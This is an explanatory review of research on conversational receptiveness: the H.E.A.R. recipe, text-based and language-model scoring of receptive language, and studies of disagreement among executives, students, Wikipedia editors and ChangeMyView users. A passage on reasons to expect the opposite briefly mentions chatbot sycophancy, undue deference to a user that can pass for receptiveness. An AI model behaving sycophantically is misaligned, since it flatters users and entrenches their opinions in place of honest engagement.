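# Conversational receptiveness and persuasion in human and AI dialogue

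## What conversational receptiveness is and how it might change minds

Conversational receptiveness is language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view, without giving up one's own. Psychologists who study conflict named the idea around 2020 and have tested it mostly on people who disagree about politics. Researchers have since applied it to language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a conversation. They ask whether a receptive partner changes people's minds about the issue, and whether such a partner makes people think better of those who disagree with them and more willing to talk to them. These are separate questions, because evidence of one effect would not establish the other.

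Suppose someone wants better cabinet hardware for a new building and a colleague thinks it costs too much. The colleague can just say, "I hear you, but we just don't have the budget." Or the colleague can first restate the worry that poor hardware will spoil the look of the whole building, acknowledge that high quality clearly matters to the other person, and then say there is no money for it. The example comes from *Ways to keep talking — and maybe find way forward — amid riven times* (Minson, 2026), an excerpt from a book by Julia Minson, a Harvard professor who helped develop the idea of conversational receptiveness. Minson claims that people react differently to the two replies, even though both refuse the request.

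### The definition and its neighbours

*Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for language that communicates a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. Receptiveness in this sense depends on what the other person can hear or read, whatever the speaker privately feels.

Dispositional receptiveness is a person's general readiness to seek out, consider and fairly judge opposing views. *Why Won't You Listen to Me?* (Minson, Chen and Tinsley, 2020) measures it with an 18-item questionnaire. High scorers chose to take in proportionally more from senators of the opposing party, their minds wandered less during a speech they disagreed with, and they judged arguments for and against a policy more evenly. But people are poor judges of how receptive they seem to others. *Why Won't You Listen to Me?!*, a separate set of lecture slides by Minson,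 reports a low correlation between people's ratings of their own receptiveness and their partners' ratings of them. When Yeomans and colleagues had government executives argue about policy, being rated receptive by a partner predicted being seen as a better teammate and adviser, but rating oneself as receptive did not.

Minson and Chen (2022) reviewed this research in *Receptiveness to Opposing Views* and argued that receptiveness arises between people during a conversation. In their account, it depends on both parties' dispositions and visible behaviour, and the counterpart's behaviour strongly influences how receptive a person is. If they are right, training one person may be enough to change how both behave.

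Receptiveness differs from politeness, since a person can be courteous without ever addressing what the other side said. According to a short guide from Northwestern University, the difference is whether the other person feels heard. Minson says that people who are told to sound more receptive, without further guidance, become polite and formal instead of engaging with the other side.

A receptive speaker also does not have to agree. In *Yes "We" Can* (Gelfand, 2023), the Stanford marketing professor Zakary Tormala explains that openness means being willing to engage with the person who holds the view. Receptiveness does not require concession either, but the two often occur together in natural speech. Minson's slides show two real replies about confrontations between police and minority suspects, both from writers who thought the outcry had gone too far. One writer, whose reply scored in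 the 2nd percentile for receptiveness, warned that over-reaction could be deadly because officers would stop going into dangerous neighbourhoods. The other, whose reply scored in the 96th percentile, began by expressing understanding, conceded that these problems had probably stayed hidden for a long time, and then said that public attention sometimes goes to the wrong place. The second writer kept the main point but made a concession before stating it. An experiment that varies either receptiveness or concession may therefore easily vary the other.

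Active listening, which researchers also call high-quality listening, is attentive, non-judgmental behaviour such as paraphrasing and asking questions. It overlaps with receptiveness, since a good paraphrase is part of both, but receptiveness is a way of stating one's own opinion, which a listener may never do. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024), a study of how to reword comments, adopted the concept for this reason, to measure openness in the act of disagreeing. Listening also includes nods, posture and eye contact, and Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, object that readers of listening studies cannot tell which of these components produce the effects. Written words are easier to count and to teach, but a text-based measure may miss part of how people convey receptiveness in speech. *Spoken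 disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* (2026) suggests that they may convey it partly by how they sound.

### The H.E.A.R. recipe

Minson and her colleagues condensed the most useful features of receptive language into a four-part recipe, H.E.A.R., which people can learn in a few minutes. The example phrases here come from Minson's book excerpt and slides.

H is for hedging claims, with words such as "sometimes", "perhaps" and "most", or an opening such as "I think it's possible that…". Hedging leaves room for exceptions and shows the other person that the question is still open.

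E is for emphasising agreement, as in "We are both concerned with…". People who disagree about abortion can agree that parenting is hard work, and managers who disagree about staff cuts can agree that client satisfaction comes first. Minson's reason for emphasising agreement is that people who know they disagree tend to exaggerate how far apart they are.

A is for acknowledging the other perspective, as in "What I think you are saying is…". It is the most familiar part of the recipe and probably the one people do worst. "I hear you, but…" has become a joke on social media because people say it without showing that they listened. Minson recommends restating the other person's point in one's own words before answering it.

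R stands for reframing in positive terms. Instead of "I hate it when people interrupt me", the speaker says "I would really appreciate your letting me finish." The request is the same, but the new wording has no negations or hostile verbs.

Minson also advises against using explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore", which can sound condescending, and the words "just", "simply", "merely" and "only", which belittle the other person's view. This advice is hard to follow, and Minson's own model reply about the cabinet hardware uses "just" in its last sentence, "I just don't think we have the budget."

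She insists that none of this alters the core of the message. That is easy to believe of acknowledgement and positive framing but less clear for hedging, since "most of the time women do just as well in high-stress jobs" is a weaker claim than the same sentence without "most of the time". A reader who ends up less opposed to the speaker may have responded to the speaker's manner, or just to a claim that is easier to accept.

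### What the studies measure

When a conversation between opponents goes well, several different things may have improved, and studies measure them separately.

Attitude change is movement in a person's own position on an issue, for instance on a scale from 1 (strongly against the death penalty) to 7 (strongly for it). Issue polarisation is how extreme that position is, which researchers often measure as its distance from the middle of the scale. A person's attitude can change without becoming more or less extreme. Moving from 7 to 6 makes a person less extreme, but moving from 5 to 3, a change twice as large, leaves them one point from the midpoint, as they were before.

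Affective polarisation is dislike of people who hold opposing political views. Because it concerns the whole group, a better rating for one pleasant opponent is only indirect evidence that it has fallen. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's own beliefs and knowledge may be mistaken or incomplete. In an abstract that Heterodox Academy reprints, Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann found that people with more intellectual humility were more open to learning about the opposing side's views. Most studies measure willingness to talk again by asking people about it.

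There is no reason to expect all of these to change together. An obnoxious opponent with good evidence may change someone's mind but never get a second conversation, while a gracious one may be welcome back for years because nobody feels pushed. Even closely related measures respond to different things. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States. A respectful tone and evidence-based arguments both made readers more open to other viewpoints, but a signal of willingness to compromise did not. The researchers separately recorded whether people clicked a link to learn more, since people can easily say they are open without acting on it.

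*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties* points out that scholars dispute whether disagreement over policy is harmful, and many regard it as a foundation of democracy, but they broadly agree that prejudice against opponents is damaging when it stops people from cooperating. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues therefore measured how people judged each other and whether they wanted further contact, but did not test whether anyone's attitude to the issue became less extreme. They suggest that receptiveness may be most useful where nobody is going to change position.

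People who talk receptively probably differ from others in many ways, so good outcomes among them are weak evidence that receptive talk caused those outcomes. With random assignment, chance decides who receives, say, the H.E.A.R. training, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the training. But such an experiment tests the training as a whole and cannot show whether the hedges or the acknowledgements caused the difference. Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, which makes it hard to search afterwards for a result that supports their theory.

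Effect size d is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of 0.2 is a shift of 0.3 points. If the answers are also normally distributed, the average member of the treated group scores higher than about 58% of the untreated group. Small effects are normal in this field. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* (Itzchakov and DeMarree, 2022), a review of how conversation partners influence each other's attitudes, reports a lasting effect of d = 0.08 from non-judgmental conversations with members of the public, and notes that this is larger than the effect of the average political campaign advertisement. Counselling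 sessions that help adolescents talk through their own mixed feelings about drugs had a larger effect, at d = 0.44.

### Four routes to a changed mind

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a conversation partner's manner might affect someone's beliefs about the death penalty. These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

The most developed explanation is about defensiveness. Itzchakov and DeMarree argue that disagreement on something a person cares about is a threat, and that an open attempt to persuade adds another, to the person's freedom to hold the view. In experiments they review, people who faced disagreement over opinions they were committed to held on to those opinions and became more extreme. They propose psychological safety as the remedy, meaning the sense that one can speak up without suffering for it, which they widen to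 include feeling accepted by the other person. Safety in this sense is more than the absence of threat, since partners in a good marriage can attack each other's opinions and both still feel accepted. In that state, they argue, a person can consider a challenge without having to fight it off. Mohamed Hussein, who works with Tormala, told Gelfand that signals of openness help for much the same reason, because people who feel heard become less defensive. In an interview carried by DailyGood, Minson applies the point to hedging, saying it leaves the other person less tempted to counter-argue.

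If defensiveness is the obstacle, receptive language should reduce counter-arguing, and it should help most on topics that people hold dear. Because lowered defences only make people more open to an argument, a receptive speaker with a good argument should persuade more people than either a blunt speaker with the same argument or a receptive speaker with none. Threat can sometimes change minds too, which is awkward for this account and means that making people feel safe is only one way to persuade them. In a technique called paradoxical thinking, a persuader presents people with exaggerated versions of their own opinion until it starts to look irrational to them. Itzchakov and DeMarree report that this works best on people with extreme views, and that it works partly by making them feel that their identity is under threat.

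Receptiveness may also persuade by improving the speaker's reputation, since people may give more weight to an argument from someone who seems fair and sensible. Hussein and Tormala have built a general account of persuasion around this idea. Speakers often strengthen their case by admitting doubt or mentioning points against it, even though this would seem likely to weaken it. Hussein and Tormala explain this by treating such moves as acts of receptiveness, which they define as behaviour that signals openness to new information and opposing views. They identify four kinds: conveying uncertainty, acknowledging mistakes, pointing out drawbacks and asking questions. They argue that these acts persuade because the audience gets more involved in the message and thinks better of its source. The effect appears to be stronger when the source is an expert or has high status, perhaps because admitting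 possible error makes an expert sound careful but may just make a novice sound unsure.

The pair later studied pronouns. Gelfand describes their analysis of more than 272,000 comments in two political forums on Reddit, where comments with "you" were more likely to be removed and those with "we" were less likely. In experiments with heated messages, versions with "you" were also less persuasive and left people less willing to engage with the writer. The exceptions were phrases like "I hear you" and "you're right", as one would expect if readers are judging how open the writer is.

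If receptiveness works by this route, people's opinion of the speaker should improve before any change in their attitudes, and the two changes should go together. Experts should also gain more than novices. Yeomans and colleagues found that people saw messages that followed the receptiveness recipe as more persuasive, but people can find a message persuasive without changing their attitudes.

The reputational gain also depends on who is judging. Stafford, in *The costs of being open-minded*, describes experiments by Hussein and Christian Wheeler in which American adults read about John, a member of their own party, who came across the Twitter account of a typical member of the other party. Participants liked John better when he blocked the account than when he followed it in order to listen. The preference reversed when the account's owner was untypical of the party. Stafford finds the result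 credible but notes that it rests entirely on survey ratings by people recruited online. The ratings also came only from John's political allies, not from the person he might have listened to. A receptive speaker may therefore win over an opponent but be liked less by allies, which matters a good deal in a public thread and hardly at all in a private chat.

A third possibility is that people reciprocate openness. They return favours and copy each other's manners, so someone who makes a concession may get one in return. Itzchakov and DeMarree cite a 1992 study by Robert Cialdini and colleagues in which people who acknowledged that their partner had persuaded them became more likely to persuade that partner in turn, while those who voiced resistance met resistance. This is encouraging, but admitting that you have been persuaded goes well beyond receptiveness. A 2010 experiment by Frances Chen,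 Minson and Tormala tested something closer to it. A simple request to elaborate during an online disagreement made the other person act more receptively and want further conversations. If reciprocity matters, the partner's language should become more receptive as the exchange goes on. That change would not be enough by itself, because people copy each other's words without thinking, so the openness must also affect the partner's opinion.

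The last route needs no argument from the other side. Itzchakov and DeMarree illustrate it with Carla, who is thinking of quitting because her manager puts too much pressure on her. A friend listens closely and asks good questions, and as Carla talks she remembers coping with worse pressure when she enjoyed the job. She concludes, without the friend suggesting it, that the trouble is her own loss of motivation. In experiments on listening, speakers with an attentive listener reported being more aware than other speakers that the issue had two sides. They also took less extreme positions and felt less torn about the issue. Most did not switch sides, though people who talked about their negative views of another group did soften them. People who feel that others are responsive to them also show more intellectual humility.

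Here attitudes should move towards the middle of the scale, whatever the partner believes, which should lower issue polarisation even if few people change sides. This shift should be easier to find in people who already see two sides, and in one study that Itzchakov and DeMarree cite, speakers with one-sided attitudes did move less. The change might also last, as opinions that people have thought through tend to do, but most of the studies Itzchakov and DeMarree reviewed measured attitudes only once.

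### Reasons to expect the opposite

Each of these hopes has a plausible counterargument. Hedging, for example, can make a case look weak. Research on two-sided messages, which mention the opposing case as well as the speaker's own, gives this worry some support. These messages persuade better than one-sided messages when the speaker rebuts the opposing points, but worse when the speaker leaves them unanswered. H.E.A.R. asks speakers to acknowledge opposing views and leaves it up to them whether to rebut those views. Minson replies that hedging on complicated issues is a mark of good judgment. Hedging may well help the speaker's reputation, but that does not settle whether listeners adopt the speaker's position. If this worry is right, receptive speakers will get better personal ratings than forceful ones but change listeners' attitudes less.

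An opponent may also exploit a partner who seems to yield. People in conflict often compete for dominance, and research on complementarity finds that when one party behaves less dominantly, the other tends to behave more so. In *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues test for this exploitation, though they expect not to find it. In the scenario they describe, a hedge signals doubt, the counterpart takes this as licence to argue more dogmatically, and the receptive speaker ends up "linguistically bulldozed". The same transcripts can distinguish this from returned openness, because the counterpart's replies should become less receptive if the speaker is being exploited and more receptive if openness is returned.

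The remaining worry is that feeling heard strengthens the opinions people already hold. Itzchakov and DeMarree themselves provide much of the argument for this. Good listening gives speakers a clearer sense of their own attitude, which makes the attitude stronger. Outright agreement goes further. When people learned that most others shared their opinion, they became surer that it was correct, and that kind of certainty leads people to press their views on others. Itzchakov and DeMarree distinguish being understood from having one's opinion endorsed, and expect only being understood to open minds. But a speaker who relies too much on emphasizing agreement, the E in H.E.A.R., can end up endorsing the other person's opinion. Sycophancy, a chatbot's undue deference to its user, can pass for receptiveness in the same way. If the confirming effect is stronger, people will leave pleased with their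 partner and happy to talk again, but with their original opinion intact and perhaps a little firmer.

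## Measuring receptiveness in written language

To test these predictions, researchers need a way to measure how receptive a message is, and the speaker's own opinion is a poor guide. Yeomans and colleagues instead had people rate messages from the other side of an argument, then looked for the wording that distinguished highly rated messages from poorly rated ones. They trained their original model on 543 texts. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties*, the 2024 follow-up paper, presents a revised model trained on 2,860.

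### From ratings to a score

The researchers recruited the writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person wrote a reply to someone who disagreed with them, and the replies averaged about 70 words. The subject was either confrontations between police and minority crime suspects or how universities handle accusations of sexual assault. The researchers instructed some writers to come across as receptive, and the others wrote as they normally would.

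Another 5,454 people, all of whom disagreed with the writers they were judging, then rated the replies. Each read two replies and rated how receptive the writers seemed, using a version of the 18-item questionnaire for dispositional receptiveness. This gave nearly four ratings per reply, which the researchers averaged.

Next, a free package for the statistical language R counted the speech acts in each reply, such as agreeing, hedging or apologising. Anyone can now use the package to run the trained model with a single command, documented on the help page *receptiveness* (2025). *Politeness*, the guide to the package by Yeomans, Kantor and Tingley (2025), lists about forty features, including greetings, swearing and questions. The software can analyse grammar as well as vocabulary, so it treats "not bad" as positive and "not good" as negative.

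The last step was to work out how much each feature matters. Ordinary regression finds the weights that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones. With forty features, though, some will seem to predict ratings just by luck. LASSO regression guards against this by adding a penalty for large weights. It chooses the weights β that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

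Here n is the number of texts, yᵢ is the average rating of text i, xᵢⱼ is how much text i uses feature j, and β₀ is a constant. The first term is the prediction error, and the second is the penalty, which λ scales. If a feature improves the predictions too little to offset its penalty, LASSO sets its weight to exactly zero, removing it from the model. LASSO may also drop one of two features that carry similar information, so a missing feature may still matter to readers.

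The procedure initially also kept the words "I" and "you". Nearly all their influence came from phrases such as "I understand" and "you're right", which the model already counted, so the researchers removed both words by hand, leaving ten features.

| Feature | Example | Uses per 100 words | Weight | Uses × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "I mostly agree with that" | 1.02 | 0.263 | 0.268 |
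| Acknowledgement | "I understand your point" | 0.47 | 0.255 | 0.120 |
| Subjectivity | "I think that is fair" | 0.76 | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| Hedges | "I might take the deal" | 1.97 | 0.037 | 0.073 |
| Positive emotion | "great", "not bad" | 3.23 | 0.029 | 0.094 |
| Reasoning | "because", "therefore" | 0.33 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible", "not good" | 4.45 | −0.006 | −0.027 |
| Disagreement | "I don't agree" | 0.16 | −0.023 | −0.004 |
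| Adverb limiters | "just", "only", "simply" | 0.39 | −0.053 | −0.021 |
| Negations | "did not", "never" | 1.80 | −0.071 | −0.128 |

The examples for the first four features come from the software guide because the table in the accepted manuscript of the 2024 paper seems to have them the wrong way round. The table puts "I understand" beside agreement and "I agree" beside acknowledgement, and it also swaps the examples for hedges and subjectivity. The manuscript's running text matches the software guide. The table's numbers are right if only the examples are misplaced, but if the feature names are misplaced, the figures for agreement and acknowledgement should be swapped. Swapping them would make acknowledgement the more frequent of the two, but would barely change how much one use of either phrase counts, because their weights are nearly equal.

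Yeomans, Minson and their co-authors judge a feature's importance by multiplying its frequency by its weight. This gives 1.02 × 0.263 = 0.268 for agreement, 0.47 × 0.255 = 0.120 for acknowledgement, and 1.80 × −0.071 = −0.128 for negation. A single "never" lowers the score by little more than a quarter of the amount an acknowledgement raises it, but people use almost four times as many negations as acknowledgements, so negation has a slightly larger total effect. The product measures how much a feature contributes to the score of an average reply, but not how well it separates one writer from another, which also depends on how much writers differ in using it.

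The revised model supports some parts of Minson's advice more than others. It provides almost no support for the warning against "because" and "therefore", since reasoning words have the smallest weight and people rarely use them. It provides more support for the warning against "just" and "only", at least per use. Agreement contributes by far the most to the score in total. Some of these phrases presumably express agreement on a side issue while others are real concessions, and the score does not distinguish between them.

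### What 60 per cent accuracy means

The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. Each rater had read two replies to the same statement by writers who took the same side, and the model predicted which reply that rater had found more receptive. Guessing would be right half the time. The model was right 60.7% of the time, and the other people who had rated the same texts were right 60.6% of the time. A model of politeness was right 54.8% of the time and a measure of positive and negative sentiment 54.2%, so receptiveness is more than politeness or positive sentiment.

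Sixty per cent is a modest figure for both the humans and the software. Readers share some idea of what receptive language is, but they disagree a great deal about any particular message. The correlation between one person's rating and the average of everyone else's was 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the model's rating and the average human rating was 0.34. The model therefore roughly matches a single reader, and a panel of readers would probably do better. Even a perfect measure could not have reached a correlation of 1, because an average of four ratings is noisy.

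The score is much better suited to comparing groups than to judging individuals. Someone who used it to decide which of two colleagues had written the more receptive email would be wrong about four times in ten. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of messages, but systematic errors do not. For example, a sarcastic "I understand perfectly" presumably counts as acknowledgement every time. People trained in H.E.A.R. can also raise their score by adding the right phrases, so a high score after training shows mainly that they followed the instructions. Whether the training did any good depends on how their opponents react.

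The model carries over well between its two topics. When the researchers trained it only on texts about police confrontations or only on texts about campus sexual assault and tested it on the other topic, accuracy fell only slightly, to 60.1%. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because both topics are heated American controversies and paid online writers wrote both sets of texts.

### A language model as the judge

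Counting phrases misses much of what readers notice, and a language model may catch more of it. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, needed a better measure to separate receptiveness from undue deference in chatbots. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to read the same 2,860 texts and score each from 0 to 4 on ten features. Four were the parts of H.E.A.R., and four were negative features from the older software: negation, belittling adverbs, disagreement and negative emotion. The last two were open questions that invite the other person to explain, which counted in a text's favour, and cross-examining questions such as "How can you possibly believe that?", which counted against it.

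They then used ordinary regression, without the LASSO penalty, to fit the feature scores to the human ratings:

receptiveness = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₁₀f₁₀

Each f is a feature score and each β its weight. The constant β₀ is −0.470. If a reply scores 3 for acknowledging the other view, 2 for hedging and 0 for everything else, its total is −0.470 + 3 × 0.130 + 2 × 0.107 = 0.134. Negative emotion has a weight of −0.351, so adding a mild insult that scores one point would lower the total to −0.217, cancelling most of the 0.390 gained from acknowledgement.

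The older model gave negative emotion a weight near zero. The difference probably comes from what each measure counts. The older model's software counted negative words of any kind, which are hard to avoid when writing about police violence or sexual assault, while GPT-5.6 Luna was told to look for hostility, contempt or insults aimed at a person. The largest positive weight in the newer measure, 0.179, is for inviting curiosity, which is not part of the H.E.A.R. acronym. This fits Chen, Minson and Tormala's finding that just asking opponents to elaborate can make them more receptive.

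On texts held out from the fitting, the new score had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ratings, and the older software had a correlation of 0.34. Squared, these correlations mean that the new score accounts for about 23% of the variation in ratings, up from about 12%. That is a real improvement, but most of the variation is still unexplained, and Isley and colleagues call their measure an imperfect proxy. The new score is also harder to inspect than a list of phrases, and it relies on a commercial model that the company may alter or withdraw.

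The score picks out extremes that most readers would recognise. Isley and colleagues also applied it to advice on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One comment scored three standard deviations below the forum's average. It was addressed to a parent who had replaced the family's dead dog and let their daughter believe it was the same animal, and it ended, "Grow up and be a damn parent."

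### Receptiveness in real disagreements

A score that works on any text lets researchers study arguments they did not write themselves. The first such study involved 238 senior managers, mostly from American state and local government, who were attending executive courses in 2017 and 2018. The researchers surveyed the managers' opinions and paired people to maximize disagreement about the death penalty, public-sector unions or police brutality. Each pair then argued by anonymous text chat for five rounds.

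The software's scores predicted how highly managers regarded their partners, just as the partners' own ratings of receptiveness did. The survey after the chat covered the partner and the value of political discussion, but not whether anyone had changed position on the death penalty.

The 2024 paper returned to the transcripts to test whether partners affected each other's language. In the opening round, before they had read each other's messages, partners' receptiveness scores were unrelated. After that, people wrote more receptively when their partner had done so in the round before. A partner's message that was one standard deviation more receptive was associated with a reply 0.30 standard deviations more receptive. On average, managers returned openness, whereas the theory of complementarity predicts that they would exploit it.

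Yeomans, Minson and their co-authors also found that the partner who started out less receptive changed more, accounting for an estimated 88% of the average shift. They conclude that receptive people had more influence, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for convergence. Anyone with an unusually low score in one round will tend to score higher in the next, whoever the partner is. Scores could also be expected to rise after the opening round, because writers began by stating their own case and had nothing to acknowledge or agree with until they started replying. Together, these effects would raise the lower partner's score and leave the higher partner's about the same, even if neither had influenced the other.

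Because the researchers randomly paired people who disagreed, the convergence cannot come from receptive people seeking each other out. But the researchers did not assign managers to write receptively. Those who did may also have been friendlier, better informed or less committed to their position, and their partners may have been responding to those traits. Similarly, people whose receptiveness rose during the chat got better ratings from their partners, but they may have become more receptive because the conversation was already going well.

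In the discussion forums of two online courses, one on American government and one on education policy, students replied to the instructor's question and others commented on their replies. Among students who disagreed politically, a reply one standard deviation more receptive received comments 0.11 standard deviations more receptive. Cause and effect are harder to separate here because students chose whom to answer. Receptive students may prefer to comment on receptive replies, and some questions may bring out gentler answers from everyone. Controlling for how receptive the rest of the thread was and how receptively the commenter wrote elsewhere reduced the difference to 0.06 standard deviations.

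The remaining association, 0.06, was statistically significant but tiny. The thread's general tone and the commenter's own habits together explained 12.7% of the variation in comments, and adding the reply that the student was answering raised this to 13.0%. Even this small association could reflect something the controls missed. For example, readers might find a reply easier to engage with if it contains a good point.

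Wikipedia lets researchers study a more serious outcome than tone, because its volunteer editors settle disagreements over articles in writing and some discussions end in personal attacks. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) looked for early warnings of these attacks in editors' politeness. Yeomans and colleagues later tested receptiveness in the same setting by matching discussions that ended in an attack with similar ones that did not (Gino, Minson and Yeomans, *The Right Way to Talk across Divides*). Editors who wrote more receptive posts early on were less likely to be attacked by those who disagreed with them.

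The 2020 paper's abstract makes a causal claim, that receptiveness at the start of a conversation forestalls conflict at the end. The 2024 paper more accurately calls the same evidence correlational. Matching makes the discussions alike only in the respects that the researchers matched. For example, two editors may begin curtly because they quarrelled last month over another article, and that quarrel could also cause the later attack. If so, a more receptive first post might not have helped.

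### Changed minds on Reddit

None of those studies recorded whether anyone changed their view of the issue. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes their mind, they answer with the Greek letter delta and explain why. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 of these discussions. To compare style and not just content, they paired each winning argument with whichever losing argument in the same discussion had the most similar vocabulary. This gave them 3,456 pairs to analyse and another 807 for testing.

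Winning arguments contained more hedges, but they were also longer, so they had more room for every kind of word. Length alone predicted the winning opening reply about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the difference in hedging was no longer significant. They point out that cutting text also discards real information, so this does not prove that hedging is useless. At most, the data support the claim that persuasive people hedge. There is no sign that hedging hurts them, despite the worry that hedges make a case look weak.

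Support for the receptive style was mixed across other features. Calm wording was associated with success even among replies of equal length. But winning replies had fewer positive words than losing replies of the same length, which slightly weakens the idea that positive framing persuades. The best predictor of success was using different content words from the original post. A reply that only restates the other person's view would score poorly on this measure, so an acknowledgement probably needs to be followed by a new point.

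Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, used a language model to label replies in part of the same data for ten broad strategies, then used regression to predict which replies would earn a delta. Conceding and compromising had the largest positive coefficient (0.86), and building empathy was also positive (0.39). Challenging the other person's assumptions had a negative coefficient (−0.37), and even using logic and evidence had a slightly negative one (−0.16). Taken at face value, these results are the best observational evidence that a receptive manner goes with real attitude change. But the strongest predictor is again concession, in a category that also includes finding common ground, so the results cannot show whether people respond to openness or to getting part of what they wanted.

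Conceding may also be easier once the other person has begun to give way. Freeborn and colleagues tried to control for how promising each discussion already looked by having a language model forecast its outcome partway through. Even after adjustment, those forecasts were slightly worse than a simple reference forecast, so they are a weak control. Replies that rely on logic may likewise be more common where the poster is hardest to persuade.

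ChangeMyView is a favorable setting for testing persuasion because its rules require posters to accept that they may be wrong or to want help changing their view. Even so, about 70% of the active discussions that Tan and colleagues examined ended without a delta. People who have not asked for an argument may react differently. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of their findings are causal.

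### Who handled the data

Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard, co-wrote the 2020 paper. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard put Gino on administrative leave and asked journals to retract four other articles over concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of Gino's co-authors then set up a project, Many Co-Authors, to record who had collected the data for each paper. According to its entry for the receptiveness paper, Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of the five studies. All four of the paper's other authors responded to the project.

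The record is reassuring, but it consists of the co-authors' own statements, which Many Co-Authors posts without vetting. Minson, one of the four co-authors, also helped found the project. Gino did not co-write the 2024 paper, but it reuses the ratings and the executives' conversations from the earlier research. Isley and colleagues fitted their newer measure to the same ratings. The 2024 training experiments recruited new participants and asked them directly what they thought of their opponents, so those results do not depend on the older data.

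## Experiments on people who disagree with each other

Researchers have also randomly assigned some people to use receptive language in arguments between strangers about party politics, vaccines and gun laws. People think better of a receptive opponent, but there is much less evidence that they change their position on the issue, partly because researchers often did not measure it.

### A question, then a recipe

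The easiest receptive act that researchers have tested is asking an opponent to say more. Chen, Minson and Tormala reported two experiments on it in 2010, and a blog post, *How To Easily Be More Likable And Make People More Receptive* (2011), reproduces their abstract. In the first experiment, participants believed they were debating an opponent online. Some received an elaboration question, which asked for more information about their view. They rated the opponent more favourably, were more willing to talk to that person again and acted more receptively themselves than participants who did not receive one.

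In the second experiment, participants heard a speaker argue against an opinion they held, and the researchers asked some of them to prepare elaboration questions. Those participants became more open to a conversation with the speaker, thought better of the people who typically hold the speaker's view, and judged the conclusions of the speech more valid. Preparing a question probably makes a person listen harder, so closer attention could explain some of this.

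The judgment about validity is the closest either experiment came to measuring persuasion. But a listener can accept that a conclusion is well supported and still disagree with it. The abstract mentions no measure of participants' own positions, so it gives no evidence that their policy views changed.

Ten years later, Yeomans and colleagues tested a whole style of writing. In the fourth study of their 2020 paper, some writers followed a "receptiveness recipe", derived from the researchers' scoring model, when answering someone who disagreed with them. Readers from the other side saw these writers as more desirable partners for future collaboration and their messages as more persuasive.

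That last result is easy to misread, because a rating of persuasiveness is not a measurement of persuasion. Suppose a reader who supports the death penalty stands at 6 on a seven-point scale. The reader finds a critic's message fair and well put, gives it a high mark for persuasiveness, and still stands at 6. The mark may reflect the writer's skill, or a guess about how other people would react. A likeable writer may also get a better mark just for being likeable. To measure attitude change, researchers have to ask about the issue itself, ideally both before and after, and compare the readers of the two kinds of message:

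effect on attitudes = (after − before) in the recipe group − (after − before) in the comparison group

The persuasion result from 2020 is a rating, so it does not show that policy views changed. If readers of messages written with the receptiveness recipe move 0.4 points towards the writer's view and readers of ordinary messages move 0.3 points, the recipe's effect on views is 0.1 points, however highly anyone rated the messages.

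### What happens to an untrained opponent

In most real arguments, only one person will have read about conversational receptiveness, so training that person is of limited use unless it also affects the other. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* tests whether it does, in large experiments with preregistered hypotheses.

The researchers recruited 729 American liberals and conservatives as writers. Each replied to someone from the other side who had explained why that side's policies were best for the country. Before they replied, the researchers randomly assigned 354 of them to read about four markers of receptiveness, with suggested phrases, and told them to use as many as possible. Writers in this group could win $50 for writing one of the twenty most receptive messages. The other 375 read about a newly discovered species of fish and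 then replied as they would in conversation.

Next, 2,328 other people, about three for each writer, read these replies. They held the opposite politics to the writer and knew nothing about the training. They wrote back with at least three to five sentences, then gave their opinion of the writer.

Training raised the writers' average receptiveness, as scored by the model, from −0.17 to 0.35. The untrained recipients were also more receptive when they answered a trained writer, averaging −0.10 compared with −0.18 for those who answered an untrained writer (d = 0.31). If the scores are normally distributed, the average reply to a trained writer was more receptive than about 62% of the replies to untrained writers. Because recipients were assigned to writers at random, this result establishes the direction of cause and effect, which the executives' conversations could not do. The recipients'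 higher average also counts against the worry that opponents will exploit a writer who hedges and acknowledges their views.

The effect was small. Recipients' language shifted about one-seventh as much as the training had shifted the writers' language, and their replies stayed much closer to those of untrained writers than to those of trained ones. An unpublished pilot with a similar design had found a smaller effect, d = 0.125. The trained writers also had a cash incentive to use the technique heavily, which few people have when they argue with a colleague.

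Recipients might simply have been copying words, so the researchers distinguish two kinds of accommodation, the linguists' term for how people adapt their speech to each other. In direct accommodation, the recipient uses the same feature as the writer, for example by hedging when the writer hedges. In indirect accommodation, the recipient responds with a different receptive feature. If the writer hedges, the recipient may agree more often or use fewer negations.

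To separate direct from indirect accommodation, the researchers estimated how each of the ten features in a writer's message related to each of the ten in the reply. Of the 100 resulting coefficients, ten pair a feature with itself (direct) and ninety pair it with another (indirect). Direct accommodation accounted for 45% of the training's effect on recipients, indirect accommodation for 38%, and other changes in the writers' language for the remaining 17%.

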